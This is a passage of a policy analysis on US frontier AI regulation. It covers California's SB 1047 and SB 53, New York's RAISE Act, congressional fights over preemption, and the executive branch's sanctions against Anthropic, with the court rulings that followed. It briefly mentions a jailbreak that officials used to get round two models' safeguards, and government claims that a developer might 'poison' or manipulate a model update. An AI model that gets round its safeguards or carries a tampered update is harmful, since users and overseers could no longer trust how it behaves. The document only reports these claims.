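Few AI bills become law, and even fewer of those concern frontier developers. Only 14 state AI bills became law in 2023. In 2025 the National Conference of State Legislatures, which counts more broadly, found that 38 states had adopted about 100 AI measures. *Congress wrestles with AI development. Here are five bills to watch* (Bullis 2026) reported in September that members of Congress had introduced dozens of bills to regulate the AI industry or help it grow. None of those aimed at frontier developers has passed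 either chamber. Congress has passed narrower measures, such as the Take It Down Act of 2025, which makes it a crime to publish intimate images of people without their consent, including images made with AI.

### The veto of SB 1047

Scott Wiener, a Democratic state senator from San Francisco, introduced California's SB 1047 in February 2024. It covered models that took more than 10^26 operations and more than $100 million to train. Developers would have had to publish a safety plan, keep the ability to shut a model down completely, hire an outside auditor every year and report safety incidents within 72 hours. The bill would also have barred them from releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm, such as mass casualties or a cyberattack causing at least $500 million in damage.

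OpenAI, Google and Meta opposed the bill. In August, Wiener made several changes that Anthropic had asked for. He removed a proposed new regulator, replaced criminal penalties with civil ones and limited when the attorney general could sue before any harm had occurred. Anthropic then wrote to the governor, Gavin Newsom, that the bill's benefits probably outweighed its costs. Elon Musk supported the bill. OpenAI still argued that Congress should handle the issue, and several California Democrats in Congress, including Nancy Pelosi, opposed the bill.

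Wiener's amendments won over enough legislators to pass SB 1047, by 48 votes to 16 in the state Assembly and 30 to 9 in the Senate, but Newsom vetoed it on September 29, 2024. Overriding a veto takes two-thirds of each chamber, or 54 votes in the Assembly, and California's legislature has not done so since around 1980.

Governor Newsom said he objected to SB 1047 because it covered models based on their size and cost, regardless of how people used them. He argued that a smaller, specialised model might be just as dangerous, so the law could give the public a false sense of security. This cannot be the whole explanation, because SB 53, which he signed a year later, also uses a threshold of 10^26 training operations. The two bills differed much more in what they required of developers.

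### The expert report and SB 53

When he vetoed SB 1047, Newsom asked a group of experts to advise him on frontier AI. Its leaders were Fei-Fei Li of Stanford, Jennifer Chayes of Berkeley and Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar of the Carnegie Endowment, a former justice of California's Supreme Court. Their *California Report on Frontier AI Policy*, completed in June 2025, recommended more disclosure by developers, outside checks on what they disclose, a system for reporting incidents, and legal protection for whistleblowers and independent researchers. It advised against relying on training compute alone to decide whom to regulate, and it did not endorse any bill.

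*Trust but Verify* (Ziosi 2026) traces the approach of SB 53, the law California eventually passed, to this report. Because developers have most of the expertise, the state trusts them to design their own safety practices, and it gives public bodies some power to check their claims. The law is also meant to produce evidence for later laws.

Wiener's early 2025 version of SB 53 only protected whistleblowers and planned a public computing cluster called CalCompute, both carried over from SB 1047. In July, after the experts had finished their work, he added requirements that developers publish safety frameworks and report incidents. The final law gives developers 15 days to report a critical safety incident, or 24 hours if it poses an imminent public threat, and allows penalties of up to $1 million per violation, according to Brookings' *What is California's AI safety law*.

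It is hard to say which duties came from the experts, because SB 1047 had already contained much of what they recommended.

- **Kept from SB 1047:** published safety plans, incident reports, whistleblower protection and CalCompute.
- **Dropped:** the ban on dangerous releases, the shutdown requirement, penalties tied to training costs and a duty on computing providers to check their customers.
- **Added in line with the experts' advice:** a way for the public to report incidents, and a test of company size alongside the compute threshold.
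- **Recommended by the experts but missing from the law:** outside checks and protection for independent researchers.

The missing audits show the limits of the experts' influence, because legislators removed them from the bill in response to opposition.

SB 53 also set a much lower maximum penalty than SB 1047. SB 1047 would have allowed a fine of up to 10% of the cost of the computing used to train a model, and up to 30% for later violations. For a model that took $1 billion of computing, the first fine could have reached $100 million, which is 100 times SB 53's maximum of $1 million per violation. But SB 1047 reserved those fines for violations that caused serious harm or an imminent threat, while a developer can owe a penalty under SB 53 for failing to file a report.

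Newsom signed SB 53 on September 29, 2025, exactly a year after his veto of SB 1047. The experts he had convened may have made this easier, because he could adopt duties they recommended instead of borrowing them from a bill he had rejected. But SB 53 also imposed disclosure duties instead of a ban, and most large developers already published safety policies voluntarily. OpenAI had asked Newsom in August to let developers meet state requirements by following federal or European arrangements, and Anthropic endorsed the bill in September. The US Senate had also just refused to stop states from regulating AI, which removed one reason to wait.

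The law took effect in January 2026. According to Ziosi, California still has to decide how detailed developers' frameworks should be and how officials should sort through incident reports. Cuéllar has since joined Anthropic, an example of the "revolving door" that worried some of the experts Wei and colleagues interviewed.

### How New York's law changed before signature

New York's legislature passed the RAISE Act in June 2025, by 58 votes to 1 in the Senate and 119 to 22 in the Assembly. Both majorities were large enough to override a veto, but Governor Kathy Hochul still obtained most of the changes she wanted.

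New York legislators usually finish their session in June, while the governor may not decide on a bill until December. The governor can then offer to sign it if legislative leaders agree to pass specific amendments when they return. Leaders could refuse and call members back to override a veto, but they rarely override a governor of their own party. Some legislators may vote for a strict bill because they expect the governor to soften it, so a lopsided vote can overstate support for the bill as written.

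California's SB 53, which was not yet law when the RAISE Act passed, also gave Hochul an alternative model. By December, large developers already had to prepare for SB 53, so she could ask for similar wording and argue that companies needed consistent rules. The RAISE Act's sponsors, Alex Bores and Andrew Gounardes, kept a few stricter provisions, including the 72-hour deadline for reporting incidents. OpenAI and Anthropic supported the final agreement and continued to call for a federal law.

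| | SB 1047 | SB 53 | RAISE Act as passed | RAISE Act as amended |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Main financial threshold** | Over $100 million to train a model | Over $500 million in revenue | Over $100 million in total compute costs | Over $500 million in revenue |
| **Published safety plan** | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| **Ban on releases with unreasonable risk** | Yes | No | Yes | No |
| **Normal deadline for incident reports** | 72 hours | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours |
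| **Maximum penalty** | 10% of training compute cost, then 30% | $1 million | $10 million, then $30 million | $1 million, then $3 million |
| **Outcome** | Vetoed in 2024 | In force since January 2026 | Signed on condition of amendments | Takes effect in January 2027 |

The California and New York legislatures each passed a ban on dangerous releases, but the laws eventually enacted left it out. Such a ban is the duty most likely to cost a developer money, since it could keep a finished model off the market. Officials or courts would also have to decide what counts as an unreasonable risk, which is much harder than checking whether a company has published a document.

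The duties that survived in the California, New York and Illinois laws centre on transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting, according to the American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026). Some of the legislators behind these laws want to go further. Sen. Scott Wiener, Bores and Daniel Didech, the lead sponsor in Illinois, urged developers in a letter announced by Wiener's office to negotiate a "Mutually Agreed Pacing Framework" that third parties would verify. They asked for an immediate agreement but stressed that it would not replace government action.

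### The 2025 moratorium

The first major fight in Congress was over a proposal to bar states for ten years from enforcing most laws that regulate AI. House Republicans added this moratorium to a budget bill in May 2025. Its supporters chose a budget bill because the Senate can pass one by a simple majority. The bill was also so long that few members noticed the moratorium. The House passed the bill by 215 votes to 214. Marjorie Taylor Greene, a Georgia Republican who voted for it, later said she had not known about the moratorium and would otherwise have voted no, which would have defeated the bill.

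Ted Cruz, who chaired the Senate Commerce Committee, turned the moratorium into a condition on federal broadband money so that it would fit the Senate's rules for budget bills. Both versions could have affected much more than frontier AI. Americans for Responsible Innovation (2025), an advocacy group that supports AI safeguards, identified five areas at risk, including consumer protection, children's online safety and government use of AI.

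The moratorium's breadth created opponents who had little interest in frontier models. Marsha Blackburn, a Tennessee Republican, wanted to preserve her state's protections for musicians whose voices AI could imitate. She agreed with Cruz on a five-year version with exemptions, withdrew her support a day later and joined Democrats in moving to delete the provision. eWeek's *AI Regulation Preemption Bill Could Reshape Enterprise Compliance* lists state lawmakers, attorneys general, consumer advocates and some Republicans among its opponents.

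Senators were less united than the 99 to 1 vote to remove the moratorium suggests. After the deal with Blackburn collapsed, the moratorium's supporters had nothing to gain by voting to keep it, and Cruz himself voted to remove it. This proposal had failed, but many of the senators who voted to remove it still wanted some form of preemption.

Republican leaders tried again that autumn to enact preemption by attaching it to the annual defence bill, which Congress almost always passes. They gave up in early December because they lacked the votes.

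### The executive order against state laws

President Trump signed an executive order on December 11, 2025. It told the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court, the Commerce Department to list laws it considered too burdensome, and agencies to look for ways to withhold funds from states with such laws. It also called for a legislative proposal for Congress. An executive order cannot cancel a state law, so the states' frontier AI laws would stand unless a court struck them down or Congress overrode them.

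Hochul signed the RAISE Act about a week later, and Illinois enacted its law the following July, so the order did not stop states whose leaders were determined to act. It may have discouraged other states from starting, but this is hard to assess because bills that are never introduced leave little evidence.

According to Biometric Update's *Senate Republicans press national AI framework to preempt states*, the White House later called on Congress to stop states from regulating AI development, because development crosses state lines and affects national security. States would keep their general laws, including those that protect children and consumers, and their power over where companies build data centres. According to Just Security, state reporting requirements for frontier developers would be among the main laws preempted.

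### From the June draft to the FRONTIER Act

On June 4, 2026, Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan released a 269-page draft called the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act, the first serious attempt to trade preemption for federal duties. Roll Call reported that it would have overridden state laws "specifically regulating the development" of AI models for three years. In return, developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue would have had to publish safety frameworks, with fines of up to $1 million a day for breaking the rules. State attorneys general could have helped enforce the federal standards.

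The draft covered more than the three states' safety laws. The *Trahan Obernolte AI Framework FAQ* (2026), from Rep. Lori Trahan's office, also listed a California law that requires developers to publish summaries of their training data, and part of another California law on labelling AI-generated images, audio and video.

Developers were promoting their own ideas at the same time. OpenAI published a blueprint for a federal framework on June 2, the same week Sam Altman met congressional leaders (Khan, 2026, *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*).

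Trahan faced opposition from her own side before the draft appeared, when Americans for Responsible Innovation ran advertisements in Massachusetts urging her to oppose a ban on state laws. On the day of the release, a House Democratic commission on AI said it could not support the draft. Roll Call's *Rush to regulate AI divides Democrats in Congress* (2026) reports that the AFL-CIO, the largest American union federation, and the ACLU, a civil liberties group, also opposed the preemption clause. Ted Lieu, one of the commission's leaders, said the commission spoke only for itself and not for the party's leadership.

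Republican leaders, who controlled the schedule, did not adopt the draft either, though three Republicans and three Democrats supported it, including its sponsors. Steve Scalise, the House majority leader, supported preemption but said he would look to Brett Guthrie, who chaired the Energy and Commerce Committee, rather than Obernolte for AI legislation.

The Institute for Law & AI, a research organisation, called the draft the best attempt so far at a federal framework for frontier AI but thought Congress should not pass it. The institute wanted narrower preemption and somewhat stronger federal powers. This suggests that some critics objected to the draft's balance between preemption and federal powers more than to preemption itself.

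Obernolte and Trahan spent seven weeks revising the text, then introduced the FRONTIER Act on July 23. They made several important changes:

- **Preemption:** The bill would override state duties only on catastrophic-risk transparency, audits and incident reports, instead of all state laws on developing models.
- **Duration:** The three-year limit disappeared. The preemption section in the text from the U.S. House of Representatives has no expiry date.
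- **Coverage:** Anyone who trains a model above the compute threshold would have some duties, regardless of revenue. *Congress moves at tech pace*, a post on LessWrong, points out that the June draft would have missed a well-funded laboratory with nothing to sell. It estimates that the heaviest duties would apply to about five companies.
- **Whistleblowers:** The June draft included protections for them. The FRONTIER Act offers no channel for reporting violations, according to Americans for Responsible Innovation's *FRONTIER Act Improves on Prior Proposal, but Requires Critical Changes*.

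The revision won over some sceptics. *What They're Saying*, from the office of Rep. Lori Trahan, collects statements from supporters, so it is not a balanced sample, but several of those supporters had criticised the June draft. Encode AI, a safety advocacy group, called the new bill "meaningfully better". Others still wanted changes. AVERI, which researches AI auditing, asked Congress not to override state laws until their federal replacements were ready. Large developers would have a year after enactment to publish their frameworks, but the preemption section specifies no delay. If preemption took effect immediately, developers could spend months under neither set of rules.

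The bill could also have troubled the White House. Its emergency procedure would be the only way for any federal official, including the president, to restrict a model because of an imminent catastrophic risk. A president who preferred to act without written findings or court review would have had reason to object to this limit, even while welcoming the preemption clause.

Four of the six sponsors sat on the Energy and Commerce Committee (Restrepo 2026, *The FRONTIER Act Explained*). Their seats gave them some influence over the committee but not control of its agenda, and the bill was still pending there in September.

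### The Senate in September 2026

The summer's break-ins and Jacob Coxon's resignation from Anthropic made more members willing to act, and some House Democrats asked Speaker Mike Johnson to delay the autumn recess until Congress had passed AI safeguards (CBS News' *As AI rhetoric heats up, Congress stalls on action* (2026)). The best chance of passing a law appeared to be a Senate bill on catastrophic risk that Cruz was negotiating with Amy Klobuchar, a Minnesota Democrat, and John Thune, the majority leader. Cruz could schedule a committee vote and Thune a floor vote, powers that Obernolte and Trahan lacked.

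*Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate* (Everett and Gold, 2026) reported on September 29 that the talks were at a standstill and that no committee would vote before the election. Cruz said any vote would have to wait for the "lame duck" session, the weeks between the election and the start of the new Congress.

On the day Trump and technology executives agreed on voluntary commitments at the White House, Senator Mark Warner asked the Senate to pass a safety bill by unanimous consent. Under the bill, according to Roll Call's *Congress continues back-seat role as AI execs feted at White House* (2026), an AI Safety Board in the Commerce Department would set enforceable technical standards. Frontier developers would have to give the board access to new models at least 45 days before release and report incidents within 30 days, or within 72 hours if there was an imminent threat to national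 security.

Cruz objected, which was enough to block the request. He said the bill gave the board and the Commerce Department too much power, and he wanted a role for "independent judges". He also insisted that any federal standard deal with the "patchwork" of state laws, warned against acting hastily and described AI as a race with China.

Warner almost certainly did not expect the bill to pass, since it had no number and Cruz was negotiating a different bill. But asking for unanimous consent forced an opponent to object in public five weeks before an election. The Senate had passed the Take It Down Act by unanimous consent in February 2025, but that law left the states free to regulate AI developers.

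Warner's bill also shows that the strictness of a federal law depends on the state laws it replaces. The bill's provision for access to models before release would have gone further than any of the three state laws, but its deadlines for reporting incidents were longer than California's 15 days and 24 hours. If Congress had added preemption to satisfy Cruz, developers would have faced stricter rules before release but longer reporting deadlines afterwards.

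Not all Republicans shared Cruz's position. On the same day, Josh Hawley called for mandatory testing of models before release, but Speaker Johnson promised only that Congress would "continue to assess and further deliberate".

### Why preemption kept blocking agreement

The federal proposals differed greatly in what they would have taken from the states and what they offered in exchange.

| Proposal | State laws it would override | Federal rules in exchange |
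|---|---|---|
| House moratorium, May 2025 | Most laws regulating AI, for ten years | None |
| White House framework | Laws on AI development and others it considers too burdensome | A "minimally burdensome" national standard |
| Obernolte-Trahan draft, June 2026 | Laws specifically on developing models, for three years | Safety frameworks and daily fines |
| FRONTIER Act, July 2026 | New duties on catastrophic-risk transparency, audits and incident reports | Safety frameworks, audits, incident reports and emergency orders |
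| SAFE AI Act outline, November 2026 | None that give stronger protection | Safety frameworks, incident reports, civil penalties and emergency powers |

Supporters of preemption argue that one national standard would protect everyone and let companies plan. Obernolte and Trahan wrote in *America Needs One National Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (Bloomberg Government) that protections should not depend on a person's "zip code". A practical argument for preemption is that developers normally sell the same model in every state, so a few large states can in effect set policy for the whole country, although most Americans cannot vote for those states' legislators.

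Opponents of preemption reply that Congress rarely updates its laws, while states can respond quickly. They prefer a federal floor that states can exceed. Center for American Progress (2025), a left-leaning think tank, cites the Clean Air Act as an example. Under such a floor, a developer might still face several different audits or reporting forms, a burden that preemption is supposed to remove. The federal law could reduce this burden by making states accept federal paperwork wherever their requirements match the federal ones.

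A deal on federal preemption became harder to reach as more states passed laws. In early 2025, Congress could have overridden state frontier rules that were mostly still proposals. By the summer of 2026, Democrats were being asked to give up existing laws in three states, so a weak federal standard would have left them worse off than no agreement. The same laws made preemption more valuable to developers and the White House. In veto-player terms, each side had less reason to accept the other's minimum demands.

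Data privacy followed a similar course. In 2022, a House committee approved a national privacy bill by 53 votes to 2, but Speaker Pelosi did not bring it to the floor after California's leaders objected that it would weaken their state's protections by preempting them. Preemption was not the only dispute, but it stopped a bill with far more committee support than any frontier AI bill has had so far.

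Agreement on AI was still possible. Americans for Responsible Innovation, one of the strongest critics of the June draft, lists narrow and conditional preemption among its terms for a federal law. But the federal standard had to be strong enough for such groups and light enough for a White House that wanted to free developers from state rules. Settling preemption alone would not have produced a law, because the sides also disagreed about the federal regulator, as Cruz's complaint about the power of Warner's safety board shows.

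Developers complicated the bargain by circulating their own versions. In October, Politico published a draft federal bill that Anthropic had been sharing with lawmakers. In *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach*, Hashim (2026) judged the draft much weaker than the FRONTIER Act and warned that passing it could prevent stronger regulation later. Anthropic had supported SB 53 and spent heavily on politicians who favour safeguards, so a developer can support regulation in general but want a lighter law than its political allies do.

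### After the 2026 midterms

Democrats will control both chambers from January 2027. They will choose the committee chairs and decide which bills reach the floor, so Scalise, Guthrie and Cruz will lose the scheduling powers they held in 2026. Democrats will still need Republican votes to end debate in the Senate, and President Trump can veto any bill that passes.

House members began to move away from preemption soon after the election. On November 19, two Democrats, Sara Jacobs of California and Don Beyer of Virginia, joined a Utah Republican, Celeste Maloy, in publishing an outline of the SAFE AI Act. It would require safety frameworks and incident reports from frontier developers, allow civil penalties and give officials emergency authority over dangerous models. Jacobs called it "a floor – not a ceiling" in *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation*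 (2026), from her office. Maloy said it left room for Utah and other states to set their own safeguards. Her support shows that a federal floor can appeal to Republicans who want to protect their states' powers. But the sponsors were still writing the bill.

By early December, Hashim, Irwin and Ford had reported that even a revised FRONTIER Act would leave stronger state laws in place. Obernolte and Trahan had first limited preemption by time, then by subject, and then largely given it up. The election is a likely reason, since Democratic committee chairs have little incentive to weaken Democratic states' laws. The summer's incidents and months of criticism from safety groups may also have contributed.

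Dropping preemption makes a bill easier to pass in a Democratic House but removes the part that Republican leaders and the White House most wanted. Londono (2026), in *The New Congress Has a Unique Opportunity for a Sensible Approach*, argues that the threat of a veto could push Congress towards a light federal law. The Cato Institute, which published the article, favours limited government and so hopes for this outcome. Democrats could also pass a strict bill, let Trump veto it and campaign on the veto in 2028.

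Smith (2026), in *What the Blue Wave Means for AI Policy*, expects differences between state laws to continue but thinks the new Congress could produce a federal standard and tougher oversight. Tougher oversight is more likely than a federal standard, because the new committee chairs can hold hearings and issue subpoenas without the president's agreement. The sponsors of the FRONTIER Act and other pending bills will have to reintroduce them in January. New York's law takes effect the same month, so states will gain experience enforcing frontier AI rules while Congress debates whether to replace them.

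### What a few cases can prove

These histories can disprove sweeping claims. California and New York enacted their laws despite industry lobbying and threats of litigation from Washington, so developers' opposition does not always stop a law. The moratorium failed even with support from the White House and much of the industry. Governors also sometimes accept audits, since Illinois enacted them in 2026 after California dropped them in 2025.

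The cases are much weaker evidence for general rules. Two legislatures passed a ban on releasing dangerous models, and both governors rejected it. If each governor had been equally likely to accept or reject such a ban, both would still have rejected it a quarter of the time. The decisions were also not independent, because Hochul was working from the text that Newsom had signed. Both are Democrats who govern states with large technology industries, so other governors might decide differently.

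It is hard to tell what changed Newsom's mind. The governor, the sponsor and the subject stayed the same, but the content of the bill, the expert advice, the developers' positions and events in Washington all changed within that year. Comparing provisions within SB 53 avoids some of this difficulty. The experts recommended both incident reports and outside checks, and legislators considered both at the same time. Only incident reports survived, so expert support was not enough to save outside checks, which developers opposed.

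Bills that reach a governor or attract national news are also unusual. Most bills die in committee, often without a recorded vote, and it may never become clear whether a company, a budget problem or a lack of interest was responsible. Researchers who study only famous bills will tend to overestimate the importance of governors and underestimate that of committee chairs.

The next Congress will better test whether the White House insists on preemption, because control of the committees will change while the president stays the same. If Trump signs a bill that leaves stronger state rules in place, that will show the White House could give up its demand for preemption. If he vetoes such a bill mainly because of the state rules, the dispute will have outlasted the committee chairs who blocked agreement in 2026.

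## How the US executive has treated individual developers

While Congress debated frontier AI laws, the executive branch used its existing powers. Between February and June 2026, it shut Anthropic out of military work, then cut off access to two of the company's new models. Anthropic had campaigned for AI rules that the Trump administration opposed, so the case is a prominent test of the prediction that officials with wide discretion favour political allies and punish critics.

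### Political connections in other industries

Researchers have looked for political favouritism in industries with enough companies to compare. In *Lobbying on Regulatory Enforcement Actions*, Lambert (2019) found that regulators were 44.7% less likely to take enforcement action against American banks that lobbied than against those that did not. Good behaviour does not seem to explain the gap, since the lobbying banks took more risks and performed worse. In *Corporate Lobbying and Fraud Detection*, Yu and Yu (2011) found that companies that lobbied hid fraud for 117 days longer on average, and that regulators were 38% less likely to detect it. But a company that can afford lobbyists may also be better at concealing fraud.

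*The Mortality Cost of Political Connections* (Fisman and Wang, 2015) studied workplace deaths at Chinese companies. Politically connected companies had a death rate two to three times that of other companies, and the pattern held within the same companies over time. Connected companies also received fewer reports of major safety violations, but this difference disappeared in years when they had a fatal accident. Connections may therefore protect a company only until something goes visibly wrong.

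The closest parallel to the AI case is the first Trump administration's handling of exemptions from its tariffs on Chinese goods. Officials decided companies' applications one by one, with wide discretion. *The Political Economy of Tariff Exemption Grants* (Fotak, Lee and colleagues, 2025) examined 7,015 applications, about 15% of which were approved. An increase of one standard deviation (a measure of how much donations vary between companies) in donations to Republicans raised a company's chance of approval by about 4 percentage points, while the same increase in donations to Democrats lowered it by more than 3 points.

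Military and civilian contracts can follow party control too. In *Politically Connected Boards of Directors and the Allocation of Procurement Contracts*, Goldman, Rocholl and So (2013) found that after control of Congress changed in the 1994 elections, companies whose directors had ties to the winning party gained federal contracts, while those with ties to the losing party lost them.

These averages cannot show why one company was treated as it was. If 15 of every 100 ordinary applicants win a tariff exemption and 19 of every 100 Republican donors do, the donations may explain 4 of the donors' 19 approvals, while the other 15 would have succeeded anyway. Deciding whether politics explains Anthropic's treatment requires evidence about that decision itself.

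### The dispute over two uses of Claude

American defence and intelligence agencies had used Anthropic's Claude models since 2024. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) recounts the history from undisputed facts. The Defense Department, which now calls itself the Department of War, gave Anthropic Top Secret clearance after 18 months of vetting and signed an agreement with the company worth up to $200 million in July 2025.

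Anthropic's terms for military users had always prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare, in which AI would kill without a person making the decision. Anthropic could not see how the department used Claude and had no technical means of enforcing these limits.

In autumn 2025 the department asked Anthropic to allow "all lawful uses" instead. Anthropic dropped most of its other restrictions but kept these two. It argued that Claude was not reliable enough for autonomous killing, and that surveillance law predated AI's ability to combine information about people. The department argued that a supplier should not have a veto over lawful military operations. In January 2026 Pete Hegseth, the defence secretary, ordered officials to put the "any lawful use" term in every AI contract.

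On February 24 Hegseth met Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, and gave the company three days to accept. If it refused, the department would designate it a supply-chain risk, a label that excludes a supplier from military systems. Or the department might invoke the Defense Production Act to compel Anthropic to provide Claude without restrictions. Together, the threats treated Claude as both a danger to national security and essential.

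Amodei refused in a public statement on February 26. The next afternoon, President Trump called Anthropic a "RADICAL LEFT, WOKE COMPANY" on social media and ordered every federal agency to stop using its products. About an hour later, Hegseth announced the designation and said that no company doing business with the military could do any business with Anthropic, even on unrelated work.

The formal documents came afterwards. Emil Michael, the under secretary negotiating with Anthropic, explained the supposed risk in a four-page memo dated March 2, and Hegseth signed the formal decision on March 3. On March 4, the day Anthropic received the notice, Michael emailed Amodei about the latest draft contract and said, "I think we are very close here."

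Agencies outside the dispute, including the Treasury and the State Department, were already ending their use of Claude. More than 100 business customers contacted Anthropic with concerns, and the company estimated that the full measures could reduce its 2026 revenue by billions of dollars.

### Judge Lin's ruling

Anthropic sued in both California and Washington because Hegseth had acted under two laws, and Congress had assigned challenges to actions under each law to a different court. In California, Judge Rita Lin suspended the measures on March 26 and ruled for Anthropic on most of its claims on August 27.

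Lin found that the government had unlawfully retaliated against Anthropic for its speech. Anthropic first had to show that its public criticism was a substantial motive for the sanctions. Trump and Hegseth had attacked the company's ideology and "arrogance" in posts, and Michael had written in a memo that the risk had grown partly because Anthropic was behaving in an "increasingly hostile manner through the press".

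The government then had to show that it would have imposed the same sanctions anyway. It argued that Anthropic's refusal to change its terms would have been enough. Lin rejected this because the two restrictions had been in force for two years, and nobody had recorded a supply-chain risk before the dispute became public. The government had also argued that Anthropic might secretly alter a future model regardless of what the contract allowed. Lin took this as a concession that signing the contract would not have prevented the sanctions.

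The government's security argument changed during the case. Michael first warned that Anthropic might switch off or alter Claude during a military operation. Anthropic gave evidence, which the government did not rebut, that it cannot reach a model once the department has installed it and that the department tests every new version. Government lawyers then argued instead that Anthropic might "poison" an update, but conceded that its technology was no riskier than any other "black box" AI model, one whose inner workings people cannot fully inspect.

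Lin also found that the designation broke the law it relied on. Congress passed that law in 2010 to protect military systems from sabotage, and an open argument over contract terms is not sabotage. The department's rules require a risk assessment from the under secretary for intelligence, but the assessment came from Michael. The record contained no discussion of less intrusive measures, such as replacing Claude. The company also had no chance to respond before the sanctions took effect, which violated its right to due process.

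Lin's ruling left the department free to choose another supplier instead of buying Claude. She also ruled for the government on a separation-of-powers claim and on claims against agencies that had not carried out the sanctions or had taken only interim steps.

### The D.C. Circuit's ruling

The second designation rested on the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018, as The Volokh Conspiracy's *D.C. Circuit Declines to Stay Department of War's "Supply-Chain Risk" Designation* (2026) reported in April. The federal appeals court in Washington had just refused to suspend the designation while it considered the case. The judges weighed financial harm to one company against interfering in how the military obtained AI "during an active military conflict", according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*.

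On September 25 the court upheld the second designation by 2 votes to 1. Judge Gregory Katsas, joined by Judge Neomi Rao, held that the 2018 law covers any person who may "manipulate" a product to deny its function, and that this definition "turns on what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it" (Bot Mutiny, *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label*, 2026). The department would need new versions of Claude, and Anthropic shapes Claude's behaviour whenever it trains one.

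The majority agreed that Anthropic's advocacy of AI safety was protected speech but found that this advocacy had not caused the exclusion. In their view, the department acted because Anthropic refused a contract term that the department considered essential. They also excused the lack of advance notice, reasoning that an earlier chance to reply would have made no difference. The department had sent its reasons on March 19, Anthropic had replied, and Hegseth had declined in June to change his decision.

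Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented. She argued that because the 2018 law lists "manipulate" alongside words such as "sabotage", it covers only deliberate deception and subversion, not a contractor that openly enforced restrictions the government disliked. She warned that any company that replaced Anthropic would have to accept the department's demands or risk the same designation.

| | California district court, August 27 | D.C. Circuit, September 25 |
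|---|---|---|
| **Law used** | 2010 defence procurement law | 2018 supply-chain security law |
| **Who can pose a risk** | An adversary who may sabotage or subvert a system | Any person who may manipulate a product to deny its function |
| **Why the government acted** | Mainly Anthropic's public criticism | Anthropic's refusal of a contract term |
| **Lack of advance notice** | Unlawful | Harmless, because Anthropic responded later |
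| **Result** | Struck down the designation and ruled the wider bans unlawful | Left the exclusion from military systems in place |

The two courts can both be partly right about the government's motive because they reviewed measures of different breadth. Anthropic's refusal to accept the military's terms could explain why the military stopped using Claude, but not why the Treasury did or why Hegseth told military contractors to end all business with the company. The D.C. Circuit said it had "no quarrel" with Lin's conclusions about the narrower 2010 law. But the courts disagree about whether speech caused the military's own exclusion of Anthropic.

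A judge's background might also affect how much they trust the administration. Trump appointed Katsas and Rao, who seemed sceptical of Anthropic's case when they heard it in May, according to Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label*. Biden appointed Lin. But Henderson is also a Republican appointee, so party alone does not predict the four judges' positions.

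On October 13, Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case. It argued that the ruling gives the defence secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026). The request was still pending in mid-November. In *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, Morse (2026) considers a rehearing likely because the court has reversed rulings that sided with the executive in three major cases since 2018.

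The outcome matters to other companies too. CCIA, a technology trade association, argues in *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026) that the ruling widens what can count as a supply-chain risk and leaves contractors less certain of their position. Employees of OpenAI and Google had filed a brief supporting Anthropic, even though their employers stood to gain its military business.

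### The June suspension of two models

The government acted against Anthropic again on June 12, this time using export controls. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) says the order barred all foreign nationals, including the company's foreign employees, from using Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Anthropic therefore switched off both models for every customer. Other Claude models stayed available.

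ABC News' *Anthropic says it has taken its latest AI models offline* (2026), an Associated Press report, called the controls the government's most significant step so far to restrict access to advanced AI. Anthropic had released Fable, a limited version of Mythos, to the public only that week. Ten days before the order, Trump had set up a voluntary system for the government to vet developers' advanced models before release.

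Chow (2026), in *US blocks foreign access to Anthropic’s newest AI models over security risks*, attributes the order to the Commerce Department and reports that officials had found ways around the models' safeguards. Anthropic understood the concern to be a "jailbreak", a method of getting a model to do what its safeguards forbid. After seeing a demonstration, the company said the method had exposed only a few minor, already known software flaws, which other public models could find without a jailbreak.

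If Anthropic is right about the other models, the order treated similar products differently. But the company had an interest in playing down the danger, and officials may have known more than they disclosed. The order contained no details of the security concern, so outsiders could not assess it. Anthropic accepted that the government should be able to block unsafe models but wanted a process that was "transparent, fair, clear, and grounded in technical facts".

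The suspension is weaker evidence of political punishment than the February sanctions. It followed a specific product release and a technical concern, without the attacks on the company's ideology that had accompanied the earlier bans. But it gave officials another way to act against one developer without publishing a test that applied to all developers.

### How other developers fared

The Defense Department also made agreements worth up to $200 million each with OpenAI, Google and xAI in mid-2025. xAI got its agreement in July, even though its founder, Elon Musk, had quarrelled publicly with Trump in June and Trump had suggested cancelling the government contracts of Musk's companies. Critics of the president therefore do not always lose contracts.

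OpenAI announced a new Pentagon deal on the evening of February 27, hours after the sanctions against Anthropic. Its president, Greg Brockman, and his wife had given $25 million to a super PAC supporting Trump. But OpenAI had also accepted the "all lawful" standard that Anthropic refused. Sam Altman said the deal still reflected OpenAI's opposition to domestic mass surveillance and its insistence on human responsibility for the use of force.

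Whether the contract dispute can explain why only Anthropic faced sanctions depends on what OpenAI's contract allowed. If OpenAI got the same enforceable limits that Anthropic had requested, the dispute cannot be the explanation. It could be if the contract merely repeated what the law already required, because the two companies would then have taken different positions. Only parts of the contract are public. In an internal memo that leaked in March, Amodei called OpenAI's safeguards "safety theater" and said the department disliked Anthropic for failing to support Trump and for supporting AI regulation. The memo is evidence of how Amodei saw the dispute, but it does not establish the department's motives.

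Security officials could have raised many of the same objections to every developer. During the May hearing, Rao called AI "a fundamental black box", which also describes OpenAI's and Google's models. Hegseth told Anthropic that its rivals had never raised the same concerns about use, so the government's case depended on whether it trusted the company rather than on a known defect in Claude.

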